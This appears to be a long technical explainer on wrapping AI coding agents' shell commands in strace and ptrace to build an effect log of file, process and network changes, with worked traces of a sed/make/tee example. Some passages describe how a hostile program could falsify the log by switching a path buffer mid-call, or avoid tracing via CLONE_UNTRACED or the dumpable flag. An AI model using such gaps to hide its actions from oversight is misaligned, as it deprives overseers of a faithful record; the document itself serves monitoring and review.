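# Logging agent-run shell commands with ptrace and strace, and what it costs

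## What strace records when an agent runs a shell command

strace is a diagnostic program for Linux. It runs another program and writes down, one line at a time, the requests that this program makes to the operating system: to open a file, say, or to connect to another machine. Administrators and programmers mostly use it to find out why something fails, often in software whose source code they do not have.

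AI coding agents have given strace another use. A coding agent is a language model joined to an application that carries out the actions the model requests. Many of those actions are shell commands, the lines a person would type into a terminal. They make up 56.9% of all tool calls in SyFI TraceLab, a public pool of recorded sessions with the agents Claude and Codex. A shell command can alter any file that the user's account can alter, yet the session record usually holds only the command and its printed output. If the application runs the command under strace, it also gets a list of the file and network operations performed by the command and the programs it started.

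### What comes back from a shell tool

Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes a setup in which a Claude model replies with a command, and the developer's application runs it in bash, the shell that usually interprets command lines on Linux, and sends the output back as text. The application merges standard output, which carries results, and standard error, which carries diagnostics, in the order they arrive. The page's sample code reads lines from the shell until it reaches a marker line, then joins and returns them. It does not collect the exit status, the number a program returns when it finishes, which is zero for success and anything else for failure.

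Other vendors' tools return a little more. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, runs each command on Linux in a new shell with `bash -c`. According to Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, the result includes the command, the directory it ran in, the output streams, the exit code and the process IDs of anything still running in the background. Microsoft's reference for the Azure OpenAI Responses API also lists standard output, standard error and the exit code. None of these results has a field for the files that the command changed.

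By convention, Unix programs print nothing when they succeed. `rm notes.txt` deletes a file and returns an empty string with a status of zero. That command at least includes the file's name, but `make clean` can delete forty files without including any of their names. So a changed, created or deleted file may never appear in the transcript, the running record of messages, commands and results that the model works from and that a person may later read. The audit trail that Anthropic suggests to developers has the same gap, since the sample wrapper logs the command before it runs and the first 200 characters of its output afterwards.

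### Processes and system calls

Finding the missing information requires looking at a lower level than the text. A process is a running program with its own memory and a numeric identifier, the process ID. It has one or more threads, which are separate sequences of instructions that share the process's memory. To reach the disk or the network, a process has to make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to open, rename or delete files, send data, start other processes and so on. Apart from a few routes that bypass the ordinary calls, a program can affect things outside its own memory only through system calls.

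When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a small integer, the file descriptor, which the process uses in later calls to read or write the file. Pipes and network connections have descriptors too. By convention, every program starts with three: 0 for standard input, 1 for standard output and 2 for standard error.

Linux starts a new program in two steps. A process first forks, making a copy of itself called the child; the original is the parent. The child then calls exec, which replaces its program with another but keeps its process ID and most of its open descriptors. Between the two steps, the child can rearrange its descriptors, which is how the shell sends a program's output to a file or a pipe.

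A system call normally involves only the kernel and the thread that made it. Linux's ptrace interface lets one process, the tracer, observe and control another. Each thread it observes is called a tracee. According to the strace project's README, ptrace is the kernel feature that makes strace possible. When strace runs a command, strace is the tracer and every thread of the command is a tracee.

### An example command

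Suppose that an agent at work on a small C project sends its shell tool this string:

```
sed -i 's/8080/9090/' config.ini; make test | tee test.log
```

The first half of the command uses `sed` to change a port number in a configuration file. The `-i` option makes `sed` write the result back to the file instead of printing it. The second half builds and tests the project with `make`, which follows a file of build rules. The `test` rule here compiles one C file and runs the resulting test program. That program is a static binary, so it contains its own library code and loads no shared C library. The pipe sends `make`'s output to `tee`, which writes it to `test.log` and also passes it to standard output.

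The shell forks a child, which execs `sed`, and waits for it to exit. It then forks two more children, for `make` and `tee`, which run at the same time, connected by a pipe. `make` starts the C compiler. If that is GNU's gcc, it is a small driver program that starts the compiler proper, an assembler and a linker as further processes. The test program runs last. The line contains three program names, but running it creates about ten processes. The shell and its descendants make up the command tree.

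The command also touches more files than it names. GNU `sed` writes the altered text to a temporary file with a random name in the same directory, then renames that file over `config.ini`. gcc typically writes intermediate files to `/tmp` and then deletes them, and it writes the test program into the project. `tee` creates `test.log`, or empties it if an earlier run left one there. The test program may also write files of its own.

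Very little of this reaches the model. `sed` prints nothing and exits with zero whether or not `config.ini` contains 8080. If it doesn't, `sed` just replaces the file with an identical copy. Unless the shell's `pipefail` option is on, bash takes a pipeline's exit status from its last program, here `tee`, which succeeds even when the tests fail. The model then has to find any test failure in the printed text.

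### Reading the trace

An application can trace the whole command tree by putting strace in front of the shell:

```
strace -f -o trace.txt bash -c "sed -i 's/8080/9090/' config.ini; make test | tee test.log"
```

As the program's manual page, *strace(1)*, explains, `-f` makes strace trace child processes as they appear, and `-o` sends the trace to a file. Without `-o` the trace would go to standard error, where it would mix with the command's own messages and end up in front of the model. strace exits with the same status as the command it ran, so the agent gets back the text and the number it would have got anyway. `trace.txt` would include lines like these three, though the process numbers, the random file name and the memory address differ from run to run:

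```
28114 rename("./sedK2vQ9f", "config.ini") = 0
28115 execve("/usr/bin/make", ["make", "test"], 0x55d0c7a1e2b0 /* 31 vars */) = 0
28116 openat(AT_FDCWD, "test.log", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 3
```

Every line shows, from left to right, the ID of the thread that made the call, the name of the system call, its arguments in parentheses and, after an equals sign, the value the kernel returned.

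The first line comes from `sed`. The call's two arguments are the old and new names, and the zero means that it succeeded, so the temporary file replaced the previous `config.ini`. The second line is the exec call that turned the shell's child into `make`. It gives the program's full path, its argument list, and the address and number (31) of its environment variables.

In the third line, from `tee`, `AT_FDCWD` makes the kernel look up the file name relative to the process's current directory. The flags joined by vertical bars open the file for writing only, create it if it does not exist, and cut it to zero length if it does. `0666` is the permission setting for a new file, in octal notation. The 3 after the equals sign is the new file descriptor, the first number free after the standard three. The manual page shows the call that a shell makes for the redirection `>>xyzzy`, which has `O_APPEND`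 where `tee` has `O_TRUNC`. Appending keeps a file's old contents, while truncating discards them. The trace shows which happened, even though the agent's transcript would look the same in both cases.

strace also records calls that fail, printing a return value of -1 followed by the name of the error, for example `ENOENT (No such file or directory)`. Builds produce many of these errors because compilers search several directories for each header file. These failed opens change nothing on disk.

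`make` and `tee` run at the same time, so one often makes a call while the other is still in the middle of one. strace then prints the earlier call as `<unfinished ...>` and completes it further down, on a line that contains the word `resumed`. When `tee` writes to its log, the trace shows `write(3, ...)`, and a reader must go back to the `openat` line to learn which file descriptor 3 is. The `-y` option makes strace print the path beside the number. By default, strace prints only the first 32 bytes of the text being written, but it always prints file names in full.

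strace can print names and flags instead of bare numbers because it carries a decoder for each system call it knows, and Linux keeps adding calls. Paul Kranenburg wrote the original program for SunOS, the Unix system of Sun Microsystems, and Branko Lankester ported Kranenburg's version 1.5, from 1991, to Linux. Lankester also wrote the Linux kernel support that the port needed.

strace prints a system call it does not know as a raw number with undecoded arguments, which can happen when strace is older than the kernel. According to Levin's *strace 7.2 released* (2026), a new strace has come out with each new kernel version since strace 4.13. Arch Linux packaged the current version, 7.3, on 25 October 2026 (*strace 7.3-1*, 2026). Debian's package tracker lists 7.3 for the testing branch but 6.13 for the stable release (Debian, *strace*). An agent working in a Debian stable container on a host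 with a newer kernel would thus have an strace that may not know all of the kernel's calls.

### What an effect log is for

Most of a raw trace doesn't help a reader find out what a command did. Programs that use shared libraries make many calls just to load them, and compilers read far more files than they write. An effect log records only the calls from one command that changed files, started programs or used the network, so that a person, or the application around the agent, can review or undo the command's changes.

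Existing undo features show why this record is useful. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, captures the state of the code before each user prompt, and its `/rewind` command restores an earlier state. According to Anthropic's documentation, this covers edits the model makes through the file-editing tools but not files modified by bash commands. In the Agent SDK, the company's kit for building other agents, checkpoints also cover only the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools, according to Anthropic.

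In the example, a user could rewind the port change if the model had made it with the Edit tool, but not if it used `sed -i`. If the model changed the port with `sed -i` and edited the C file with the Edit tool, rewinding would restore the C file but leave the port at 9090, a combination nobody chose. If only the shell command changed files, the rewind menu would have no option to restore code.

Git fills part of the gap. If the user had committed `config.ini` beforehand, `git diff` would show the altered line, and another command would restore the old one. But by default Git does not list files that the project has told it to ignore, which commonly include compiled programs and logs, and it does not cover files outside the project directory, such as a settings file in the user's home. It also doesn't record which command or process made a change. An effect log covers files anywhere on the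 disk and records which process made each change. It can also include network connections, which leave nothing for Git to compare. For those, the log is useful only for review, since no one can take back data that a program has already sent.

By default, strace records file operations but not the full contents of the files they change. The line `rename("./sedK2vQ9f", "config.ini") = 0` doesn't show that the old file contained 8080, and the line for a deletion shows little more than the file's name and a return value of 0. The `--read` and `--write` options print all data that passes through chosen file descriptors. With `--read` on the right descriptor, the trace would preserve the old `config.ini`, because `sed` reads the whole file before replacing it. It would not preserve the old `test.log`, because `tee` never reads that file and the kernel discards its contents during the `openat` call.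 Restoring the old `test.log` requires a copy made before the command ran.

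## How ptrace stops a program at each system call

strace writes the `trace.txt` line `rename("./sedK2vQ9f", "config.ini") = 0` in two parts. ptrace stops `sed` before the kernel carries out the rename and again afterwards, and strace can examine the paused process at each stop.

### One rename, from entry to exit

strace restarts `sed` with the ptrace request PTRACE_SYSCALL, which lets the thread run until it next enters or leaves a system call. While `sed` is computing, strace sleeps in the `waitpid` system call. A parent normally uses `waitpid` to learn that a child has exited, but ptrace also uses it to report stops.

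To request the rename, `sed` loads three registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. One holds the system call number, 82 on a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, and the other two hold the memory addresses of the old and new file names. `sed` then executes the instruction that passes control to the kernel. Because strace is tracing this thread, the kernel pauses it before renaming anything. `waitpid` then returns in strace with the thread's ID, 28114, and a status number that encodes the reason for the stop.

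strace now fetches the registers. What it gets is 82 and two addresses, since the names themselves are in `sed`'s memory, which belongs to a different process. According to *ptrace(2)*, the interface's manual page, the request PTRACE_PEEKDATA copies one word from a tracee's memory. A word is eight bytes on this machine, so `./sedK2vQ9f`, with eleven characters and a closing zero byte, takes two requests. A separate system call, `process_vm_readv`, copies longer stretches in one go, and strace uses it where it can.

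Once it has the names, strace writes `28114 rename("./sedK2vQ9f", "config.ini"` without ending the line. At this point `config.ini` still has its old contents. strace issues PTRACE_SYSCALL again and returns to `waitpid`. The kernel performs the rename, puts the result in a register and stops the thread a second time. strace reads the result, which is zero, finishes the line with `) = 0` and resumes `sed`.

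Some system calls have arguments that strace can't fully print until the exit stop. When a program calls `read`, for example, it passes the address of a buffer, which the kernel fills during the call. If the call fails, there is no data to print, so strace shows only the address.

An effect log needs the exit stop because the entry stop shows only what the program requested. A tool that runs commands for an agent may kill one that takes too long, often with SIGKILL, a signal that ends the process at once, even in the middle of a system call. No exit stop follows. If the process was killed during a rename, the trace shows the call without a result, and a reader can't tell from that line whether the file was renamed.

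### The tracer's loop

strace repeats these steps for every thread in the command tree. Simplified, its main loop looks like this:

```
restart the first tracee with PTRACE_SYSCALL
while any tracee remains:
    tid, status = waitpid(any tracee)
    signal = 0
    if tid has exited or died:
        print that, forget tid, continue
    if this is a syscall stop:
        info = PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO(tid)
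        if info.op is ENTRY:
            copy file names and other data from tid's memory
            print the call's name and arguments
        else:
            print the return value and end the line
    else if this is an event stop:
        record the new process, new program or exit
    else if this is a group stop:
        PTRACE_LISTEN(tid), continue
    else:
        signal = the signal that status contains
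        print the signal
    PTRACE_SYSCALL(tid, signal)
```

A single strace process handles all the tracees, one stop at a time. A stopped thread stays stopped until strace resumes it, so each system call adds some delay to the traced program.

### Telling the stops apart

The loop handles each kind of stop differently, and strace has to identify the kind from the status number. The kernel reports both syscall stops and event stops as SIGTRAP (signal 5), which debuggers also use for breakpoints.

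| Kind of stop | When it happens | What `waitpid` reports |
|---|---|---|
| Syscall stop | A thread enters or leaves a system call | SIGTRAP, or SIGTRAP plus 128 with the option described below |
| Event stop | A fork, vfork, clone, exec, exit or seccomp match, if the tracer asked for that event | SIGTRAP, with an event number in the next byte |
| Signal-delivery stop | A signal is about to reach a thread | The signal's own number |
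| Group stop | A stopping signal, such as the one from Ctrl-Z, has halted the whole process | The stopping signal, with an extra code if the tracer attached with PTRACE_SEIZE |

By default, a syscall stop has the same status as a real SIGTRAP that a program sent with `kill`. A tracer can tell them apart by setting the option PTRACE_O_TRACESYSGOOD, which makes the kernel add 128 to the signal number at syscall stops. The result is 133, which is not a signal number in Linux, and the option adds no run-time overhead. Without it, the tracer could request the signal's details at each stop, but this takes two extra requests per system call. On Intel and AMD machines, it could also look for a particular error code that the kernel leaves in a register at entry, but *ptrace(2)* describes this method as fragile.

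At a signal-delivery stop, the program has not yet received the signal. The tracer passes it on by including its number in the next restart request. If the tracer sends zero instead, the program never gets the signal. For example, if the test program follows a bad pointer, the kernel stops the thread before delivering SIGSEGV, the signal for an invalid memory access. strace prints the signal and passes it on, and the program crashes as it would have without strace. If a tracer always sent zero, the program would return to the faulty instruction and fault again, indefinitely.

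A signal can also arrive while a thread is waiting inside a call. The kernel then ends the call early and reports its exit stop before the signal-delivery stop. In the trace, an interrupted `read` has the result `? ERESTARTSYS (To be restarted)`, and the signal and a second, complete `read` come after it. A program that builds an effect log from the trace should count the two `read` entries as one operation.

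In a group stop the signal has already taken effect, so the tracer has nothing to pass on. If the tracer treats the stop as signal delivery and restarts the thread with the stopping signal, the kernel may ignore the signal and let the thread run. A program could then keep running after the user pressed Ctrl-Z. The PTRACE_LISTEN request, available since Linux 3.4, keeps the thread stopped while still notifying the tracer of later events, such as the signal that resumes the process.

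### Entry or exit?

PTRACE_O_TRACESYSGOOD identifies a syscall stop but does not show whether the thread is entering or leaving the call. For a long time, tracers treated stops alternately as entry and exit, which works as long as they start with the right one. *ptrace*, Khabirova's description of a kernel change made with strace's maintainer Dmitry Levin, reports that if strace attached to a process during an exec call, it mistook the exit stop for an entry stop, and its tracking was wrong from then on.

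Linux 5.3 added PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO, a request that returns a small record whose `op` field indicates whether the stop is an entry, an exit or a seccomp stop. At entry, the record also holds the call's number and up to six arguments. At exit, it holds the return value and an error flag. The request works at entry and exit stops only if the tracer has already set PTRACE_O_TRACESYSGOOD.

The record also shows which set of system call numbers applies, which can matter for an effect log. A 64-bit program on an Intel or AMD machine can make a system call through an old 32-bit route, the `int 0x80` instruction, which uses different numbers. Number 38 is `rename` in the 32-bit table but `setitimer`, which sets a timer, in the 64-bit table. Khabirova notes that a tracer had no reliable way to detect which route a call used. As a result, it could log a harmless timer call while the kernel renamed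 a file.

Earlier tracers also needed separate code for each type of processor, because each keeps system call arguments in different registers. On some processors, they had to make a separate ptrace request for every argument. The new record has the same layout on every type of processor.

The information ptrace provides about a system call still contains addresses rather than file names, so strace has to read the names from the process's memory. A process can clear its dumpable flag, after which the kernel refuses to let an ordinary tracer read that memory. strace could then report that the process called `rename`, with two addresses and a result, but not which files were involved.

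### Why ptrace works per thread

ptrace attaches to threads, and each request applies to one of them. This follows from how Linux runs system calls. Every thread has its own registers and makes its own calls, so in a program with two threads, one may be waiting for network data while the other writes a file. Stopping both at every call would hold up work that has nothing to do with the call under observation.

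To trace a whole process, a tracer therefore has to attach to all of the process's threads. When strace attaches to a running process with `-p`, it follows only the chosen thread unless the user adds `-f`. In the 2021 source code by Kranenburg, Lankester and colleagues, `-f` makes strace read the directory where Linux lists the process's threads and attach to them one by one. Each trace line begins with a thread ID, so a logging tool that groups changes by process has to track which threads belong to the same process.

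### Three ways to start

A process can make its parent its tracer with the PTRACE_TRACEME request. A debugger or other tracer forks, and the child makes this request. The request doesn't stop the child, so by convention the child sends itself SIGSTOP, a signal that halts a process, to give the parent time to set its options. The child then execs the program to be traced.

PTRACE_ATTACH lets a tracer start tracing a thread that is already running. The kernel sends the thread a SIGSTOP, which the tracer is supposed to catch and discard. If another process sends a SIGSTOP at the same time, the tracer may discard that one too. Both *ptrace(2)* and *Ptrace userspace API*, a set of notes on Linux 3.0 in strace's source tree, describe this as a design bug. The SIGSTOP from attaching can also make a waiting call fail. In an example from the manual page, attaching strace to an idle process made its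 `epoll_wait` call return an error, and the process called `epoll_wait` again. A program that doesn't expect such errors may misbehave.

PTRACE_SEIZE, added in Linux 3.4, attaches without sending a signal and without stopping the thread. The tracer can set its options in the same request, and if it wants the thread to stop, it follows up with PTRACE_INTERRUPT. Seizing also cleans up several related ambiguities:

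- Group stops have their own code in the status, so the tracer does not need another request to recognise them, and it can use PTRACE_LISTEN.
- Children that the kernel attaches automatically begin with an event stop instead of a SIGSTOP.
- The kernel no longer sends an extra SIGTRAP after an exec. With the older methods it does so unless the tracer has asked for exec events, and the extra signal is hard to tell from a real one.

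In the code by Kranenburg and colleagues, strace uses PTRACE_TRACEME for a command that it starts itself only where seizing is unavailable. Otherwise the child sends itself SIGSTOP, and strace waits for it to halt, seizes it, interrupts it and lets it continue. The child then execs `bash`. Because the child stays halted until strace has seized it, strace misses none of the command's calls, and the first call in `trace.txt` is that exec. If strace attached to a shell that was already running, the trace would leave out whatever the shell had done before.

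Many Linux systems include a security module called Yama. By default, it lets an unprivileged process seize or attach to its own descendants, but not to other processes unless they have named it as an allowed tracer. When strace starts the agent's command, the command is its descendant, so strace is allowed to trace it.

### When a path changes after strace has read it

strace copies a file name at the entry stop, but the kernel makes its own copy later, when it carries out the call. One of strace's testing features depends on this order. According to *strace(1)*, the `poke_enter` setting overwrites the memory that an argument points to while the thread is at its entry stop, which would have no effect on the call if the kernel had already read that memory.

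`sed` has one thread and shares no writable memory with other processes, so nothing can change the name between the two reads. A program with two threads, A and B, offers no such guarantee, because a stop of thread A does not stop thread B:

1. Thread A calls `unlink`, the system call that deletes a file, with the address of a buffer that contains `/tmp/scratch`. The kernel stops A.
2. strace copies `/tmp/scratch` from the buffer and writes it to the log.
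3. Thread B, which is still running, replaces the buffer's contents with `notes.txt`.
4. strace restarts A. The kernel reads the buffer and deletes `notes.txt`.

The trace then contains `unlink("/tmp/scratch") = 0`, which shows the wrong file and a successful return. A second process that shares the memory could make the same switch. The destination of a network connection can be switched the same way, because the program also passes it in memory. The system call number and any flags passed in registers can't be switched this way, because the registers belong to the stopped thread.

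Reading the name again at the exit stop would reveal a change, unless B had already put the old name back. The tracer could prevent the switch by keeping B stopped until A's call finished, but the program would hang if A's call were waiting for B, for example to write to a pipe. For calls that open files, strace's `-y` option provides a better check. It prints the path of the descriptor that the kernel returned, taken from the kernel's record of the open file rather than from the program's buffer. `unlink` and `rename` return only zero on success, so they can't be checked this way.

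Ordinary compilers and test programs are very unlikely to trigger this. A program that changed a file name while one of its own threads was using it would have a bug even without strace, because the kernel might read either version. The switch matters in practice when code is trying to falsify the log, for instance a malicious package that the agent has just installed. So the file names in an effect log are good evidence of what cooperative programs did, but not reliable evidence of what a hostile program did.

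### Overlapping calls in the log

In the second half of the example command, `tee` waits for text from `make`. It enters `read`, strace prints the beginning of the line, and the call cannot finish until `make` has written something. The trace might contain:

```
28116 read(0,  <unfinished ...>
28115 write(1, "cc -static -o check check.c\n", 28) = 28
28116 <... read resumed>"cc -static -o check check.c\n", 8192) = 28
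```

strace splits the call because all the tracees share one log file. Before it starts a line for a new stop, it checks whether the previous line is still open and, if so, marks that line as unfinished. A program reading the log can join the two halves by thread ID, since a thread can be in only one system call at a time.

When one thread of a process calls exec, the kernel destroys the other threads and gives the surviving thread the process's ID. The log may therefore show the call starting under one ID and resuming under another. If two threads call exec at nearly the same time, the log contains two unfinished calls but only one resumed call. According to the notes on Linux 3.0, there was no way to tell which call had succeeded. Linux now supplies the surviving thread's former ID on request, so a tracer can match the resumed call to its start.

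If the log shows one call's result before another call's entry, the first call finished before the second began, because the kernel doesn't start a call until strace has released the thread from its entry stop. If two calls overlap, the log doesn't show which took effect first. For example, two jobs in a parallel build might rename different temporary files to the same target at the same time. Both renames may return zero, and the trace alone wouldn't show which file ended up there.

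strace offers two ways to avoid split lines. With `-ff` it writes a separate file for each process, and a companion program, `strace-log-merge`, can combine them later. Alternatively, `-z` prints only the calls that succeeded. strace must then wait for each result before printing anything, so every line is whole, but the lines appear in the order in which calls returned. A `read` that began long before a `rename` may come after it. For an effect log, `-z` conveniently removes the many failed file lookups of a build. It also removes any call that never returned, including a write that SIGKILL cut short after it had changed part of a file. Using `--status=successful,unfinished` instead keeps those calls in the log.

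## Following forks, vforks and execs

The example command creates ten processes, but strace starts only the first, the shell. Because ptrace works thread by thread, a trace without `-f` would contain only bash's own calls and omit those made by the port change and the build. With `-f`, the kernel attaches strace to every new process in the command tree.

### Attaching a child before it runs

A tracer could try to follow forks itself. A fork call returns the child's process ID, so the tracer could read that ID at the exit stop and attach to the child. Torvalds (1999), in *Re: vfork*, pointed out two problems with this method. The child may already have made several system calls by the time the tracer attaches. Also, `vfork`, a variant of fork, doesn't return until the child has called exec, so the tracer would miss everything the child did before that.

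Linux has since gained three ptrace options that avoid both problems: PTRACE_O_TRACEFORK, PTRACE_O_TRACEVFORK and PTRACE_O_TRACECLONE. With these set, the kernel attaches the child to its parent's tracer while it is creating the child. When bash starts `sed`, the steps are as follows:

1. bash calls `clone`, the general system call for creating processes and threads, which the C library's `fork` function uses. strace handles the entry stop and restarts bash.
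2. The kernel creates process 28114 and attaches it to strace.
3. bash stops before the call returns, and `waitpid` reports a fork event.
4. The child stops before it has run any of its program's code.
5. strace restarts both. bash reaches its exit stop with the return value 28114, and the child goes on to exec `sed`.

At step 3 the tracer can use PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG to fetch a number associated with the event. After a fork, vfork or clone event, this number is the ID of the new process or thread.

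The ptrace event depends on the call's arguments as well as its name. One argument to `clone` is the exit signal, which the kernel sends to the parent when the child ends. For ordinary child processes, this is SIGCHLD.

| What the tracee does | Event | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `fork`, or `clone` with SIGCHLD as the exit signal | Fork | bash starts `sed` |
| Calls `vfork`, or `clone` with the flag CLONE_VFORK | Vfork | gcc starts the compiler proper |
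| Calls `clone` in any other way | Clone | A program starts a thread |
| Calls exec successfully | Exec | The child becomes `sed` |

A `clone` call with CLONE_VFORK produces a vfork event, so *ptrace(2)* warns that PTRACE_O_TRACECLONE may not catch every `clone` call. A tracer that sets only that option will lose many of the programs in a build. `strace -f` sets the fork, vfork and clone options, but it still can't follow a child created with the CLONE_UNTRACED flag, which tells the kernel not to attach the child to the tracer.

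Children inherit their parent's ptrace options, so strace also follows their children, and so on down the tree. However, PTRACE_SETOPTIONS replaces all of a tracee's options, so a tracer that sets them again on a child can erase the inherited ones. A development version of strace had this bug in June 2011. Levin (2011) ran a tiny compilation 100 times under `strace -f`, and 17 of the traces contained seven exec calls while the other 83 contained only three.

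Vlasenko (2011), in *[PATCH] make strace handle SIGTRAP properly*, explained that he had introduced the bug by misreading a check in the old code. As a result, strace gave some automatically attached children a set of options that lacked the three for following forks, so it traced gcc but lost the programs that gcc started. Levin confirmed two hours later that removing the check fixed the bug.

### When the child stops first

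The parent and child are separate tracees, and the kernel may report the child's first stop before the parent's event. The tracer then receives a stop from a process ID it has no record of. The check that Vlasenko removed depended on whether strace had already recorded the child's parent, so this race probably explains why some of Levin's runs gave correct results.

When a child appeared before its creator's call had returned, older versions of strace kept the child stopped until the return, because only the return value showed which process was the parent. *[PATCH 1/2] remove TCB_SUSPENDED* (Vlasenko, 2011) describes how this could leave a child suspended forever if SIGKILL ended the creator after it had made the child but before the call returned. The patch let every new tracee run immediately, which was possible because strace no longer needed to know each process's parent.

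With `-f`, current strace treats an unknown process ID as a new child and adds it to its table. A tracer that builds its own effect log also needs to know the child's parent. It can let the child run, store the child's calls under its process ID, and fill in the parent when the fork event arrives. If the parent dies first and no event arrives, the log should mark the parent as unknown.

A related race arises when a program forks and exits immediately. strace used to exit as soon as its table of tracees was empty, which in rare cases happened before the child's first stop arrived. It now runs until `waitpid` reports that no children remain. This doesn't work when the user pipes the trace into another program with `-o '|program'`, because that program is also a child of strace and exits only after strace closes the pipe. A wrapper that must log every process should write the trace to a file.

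Kernel bugs have also affected fork following. Habkost (2008), in *'strace -f' regression, bisected to tracehook*, reported that then-recent kernels let a child run for some time before strace could trace it. In his test, the child exited immediately after the fork, and strace got a "no such process" error when it tried to restart it. Habkost traced the fault to a single commit that had changed how the kernel reported `clone` to tracers.

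### Rebuilding the command tree

strace writes one flat log, but the return values of the creating calls are enough to recover the tree. The option `-e trace=%process` limits the log to the calls that create, exec and end processes. For the example it would begin roughly like this, with most arguments cut:

```
28113 execve("/usr/bin/bash", ["bash", "-c", ...]) = 0
28113 clone(flags=SIGCHLD) = 28114
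28114 execve("/usr/bin/sed", ["sed", "-i", ...]) = 0
28114 +++ exited with 0 +++
28113 clone(flags=SIGCHLD) = 28115
28113 clone(flags=SIGCHLD) = 28116
28115 execve("/usr/bin/make", ["make", "test"]) = 0
28116 execve("/usr/bin/tee", ["tee", "test.log"]) = 0
28115 clone3({flags=CLONE_VM|CLONE_VFORK, ...} <unfinished ...>
28117 execve("/usr/bin/cc", ["cc", "-static", ...]) = 0
28115 <... clone3 resumed>) = 28117
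28117 vfork( <unfinished ...>
28118 execve(".../cc1", ["cc1", ...]) = 0
28117 <... vfork resumed>) = 28118
```

`clone3` is a newer form of `clone` that takes its arguments in a structure. A program that reads the log joins the split lines by thread ID and then applies a few rules:

```
for each joined call:
    if fork, vfork, clone or clone3 returned n, and n > 0:
        if the flags include CLONE_THREAD:
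            n is another thread of the caller's process
        else:
            n is a child of the caller's process
    if execve or execveat returned 0:
        the caller's process now runs the named program
for each "+++ exited" or "+++ killed" line:
    close that ID
```

Applied to the whole log, they give this tree:

```
28113 bash
  28114 sed
  28115 make
    28117 cc            (the gcc driver)
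      28118 cc1         (the compiler proper)
      28119 as          (the assembler)
      28120 collect2    (gcc's wrapper around the linker)
        28121 ld        (the linker)
    28122 check         (the test program)
  28116 tee
```

The exit lines in an effect log can show a failed test that the command's exit status hides. If the test fails, the log contains `28122 +++ exited with 1 +++` and `make` also exits with an error, but the agent still gets `tee`'s status of zero. Wrappers that use `-qq` to shorten the trace lose this information because the option removes the exit messages.

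The reader should go through the log twice, first to collect the parents and then to assign the effects. Process 28117 appears in an exec line before the line that identifies it as a child of `make`, and in a parallel build several process-creating calls may be open at once. In long builds, the reader should also close each ID at its exit line, because Linux eventually reuses process IDs.

A log reader should record each program's parent as a process, even though the log lists threads. If a worker thread of a test runner starts a program, that program is a child of the test runner's process. Threads of one process also share their open files and current directory, so the reader has to track those per process.

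When a command starts a container or a sandbox, the PID returned when a process creates a child may not match the PID on the child's lines in the trace. Such tools often create a PID namespace, a group of processes with its own numbering. Inside it, a call may return 7 for a process that strace lists as 30412. According to *strace(1)*, `--decode-pids=pidns` adds the number from strace's own namespace, and `--decode-pids=comm` adds the program's name beside each ID, which makes a raw trace easier to follow.

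A process can also outlive its parent or the command. The kernel then gives the orphan a new parent, but the log still shows which process created it.

### Exec: the same process, another program

Under strace, a successful exec produces three stops: the entry stop, an exec event and the exit stop. strace reads the new program's path and arguments at the entry stop, because the kernel has discarded the old program's memory by the time of the other two. A failed exec produces no exec event, and the old program keeps running.

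Because exec keeps the process ID, one ID can stand for several programs. If the agent had sent only `make test`, bash would normally have exec'd `make` without forking, and `make` would have kept bash's ID. Commands such as `env` and `nice` also exec the program they are given without forking. An effect log should assign each change to the program the process was running when it made the call, which is the one in its latest successful exec line. For a script, that line contains the script's path. The kernel reads the interpreter from the script's first line and loads it during the same call, so the log has no separate exec line for, say, Python.

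Exec is harder to follow in a program with several threads, because the surviving thread takes over the ID of the leader, the first thread of the process. Suppose that process 30500 has two more threads, 30501 and 30502, and that 30502 starts a program called `report` while the leader waits in the system call `pause`. The trace would include these lines:

```
30500 pause( <unfinished ...>
30502 execve("./report", ["report"], ... <unfinished ...>
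30501 +++ exited with 0 +++
30500 +++ superseded by execve in pid 30502 +++
30500 <... execve resumed>) = 0
```

The path of the new program is on a line for 30502 and the result is on a line for 30500, so a log reader that joins the two halves of a call only by thread ID would miss the program start. When it reaches the "superseded" line, it has to move the open exec call from 30502 to 30500, drop the leader's unfinished `pause` and close the other threads. ptrace reports an exit status of 0 for any thread that exec destroys, so the 0 for thread 30501 doesn't indicate whether the program succeeded.

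strace needed a change in the kernel to get this right. In Vlasenko (2011), in *execve-under-ptrace API bug*, he wrote that strace tracked its tracees by process ID, sometimes from the return value of `clone`, and called the approach hopeless. Tejun Heo, a kernel developer, had suggested reporting the thread's original ID with the exec event. Linux has done so since version 3.0, through PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG.

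Vlasenko (2012), in *[PATCH] Fix handling of test/threaded_execve.c testcase*, then made strace use the number and print the "superseded" line. Before the patch, strace reported that the leader's `pause` had returned zero, and it kept treating the vanished thread as if it were still in the middle of its exec.

The leader may have exited before the exec. ptrace delays reporting its exit while other threads are alive, so a trace can show the leader calling `exit` and its ID later running a new program. With `-ff`, strace continues the trace in the leader's file after the exec. `--quiet=thread-execve` removes the "superseded" lines. `-qqq` also removes them, but it isn't suitable for logs that a program will parse.

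### Vfork: a child inside its parent's call

In an ordinary fork, the kernel copies the contents of the parent's memory only when either process changes them, but it still has to copy the tables that describe the memory, which takes time for a large program. `vfork` skips this work, which is mostly wasted if the child is about to exec another program. The child instead runs in the parent's own memory, and the thread that called `vfork` waits until the child execs or exits. Other threads in the parent keep running.

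This wait explains the last six lines of the example log. gcc enters `vfork`, and strace prints the start of the line. gcc then stops for the vfork event. When strace restarts it, gcc sleeps in the kernel while the child, 28118, runs and execs `cc1`. gcc's call can finish only after that exec, and strace then prints its result. Everything the child does before its exec therefore appears between the two halves of gcc's `vfork` line, so readers need the ID at the start of each line to tell that those calls belong to the child.

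The exec wakes the parent slightly before the child reaches its own exit stop. Both processes then run, so the line that completes `vfork` may appear before the line that completes the exec.

If the tracer sets the option PTRACE_O_TRACEVFORKDONE, the parent also stops after the child has released it and before its vfork call returns. strace doesn't need this event because it sees the call's exit stop soon afterwards, but debuggers use it to learn that the two processes no longer share memory. Kratochvil (2008) reported in *utrace* that the option did not work in a Fedora 9 kernel. Vlasenko attached a fix two weeks later, but Red Hat closed the report as won't-fix in July 2009.

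#### Programs that start children this way

Many common tools use vfork or its equivalent, often without the word appearing in the trace:

- The GNU C library, glibc, has a function called `posix_spawn` that starts a program in one step. Since version 2.24 it has called `clone` with CLONE_VM, which shares the memory, and CLONE_VFORK, which makes the parent wait. Newer versions use `clone3` where the kernel has it.
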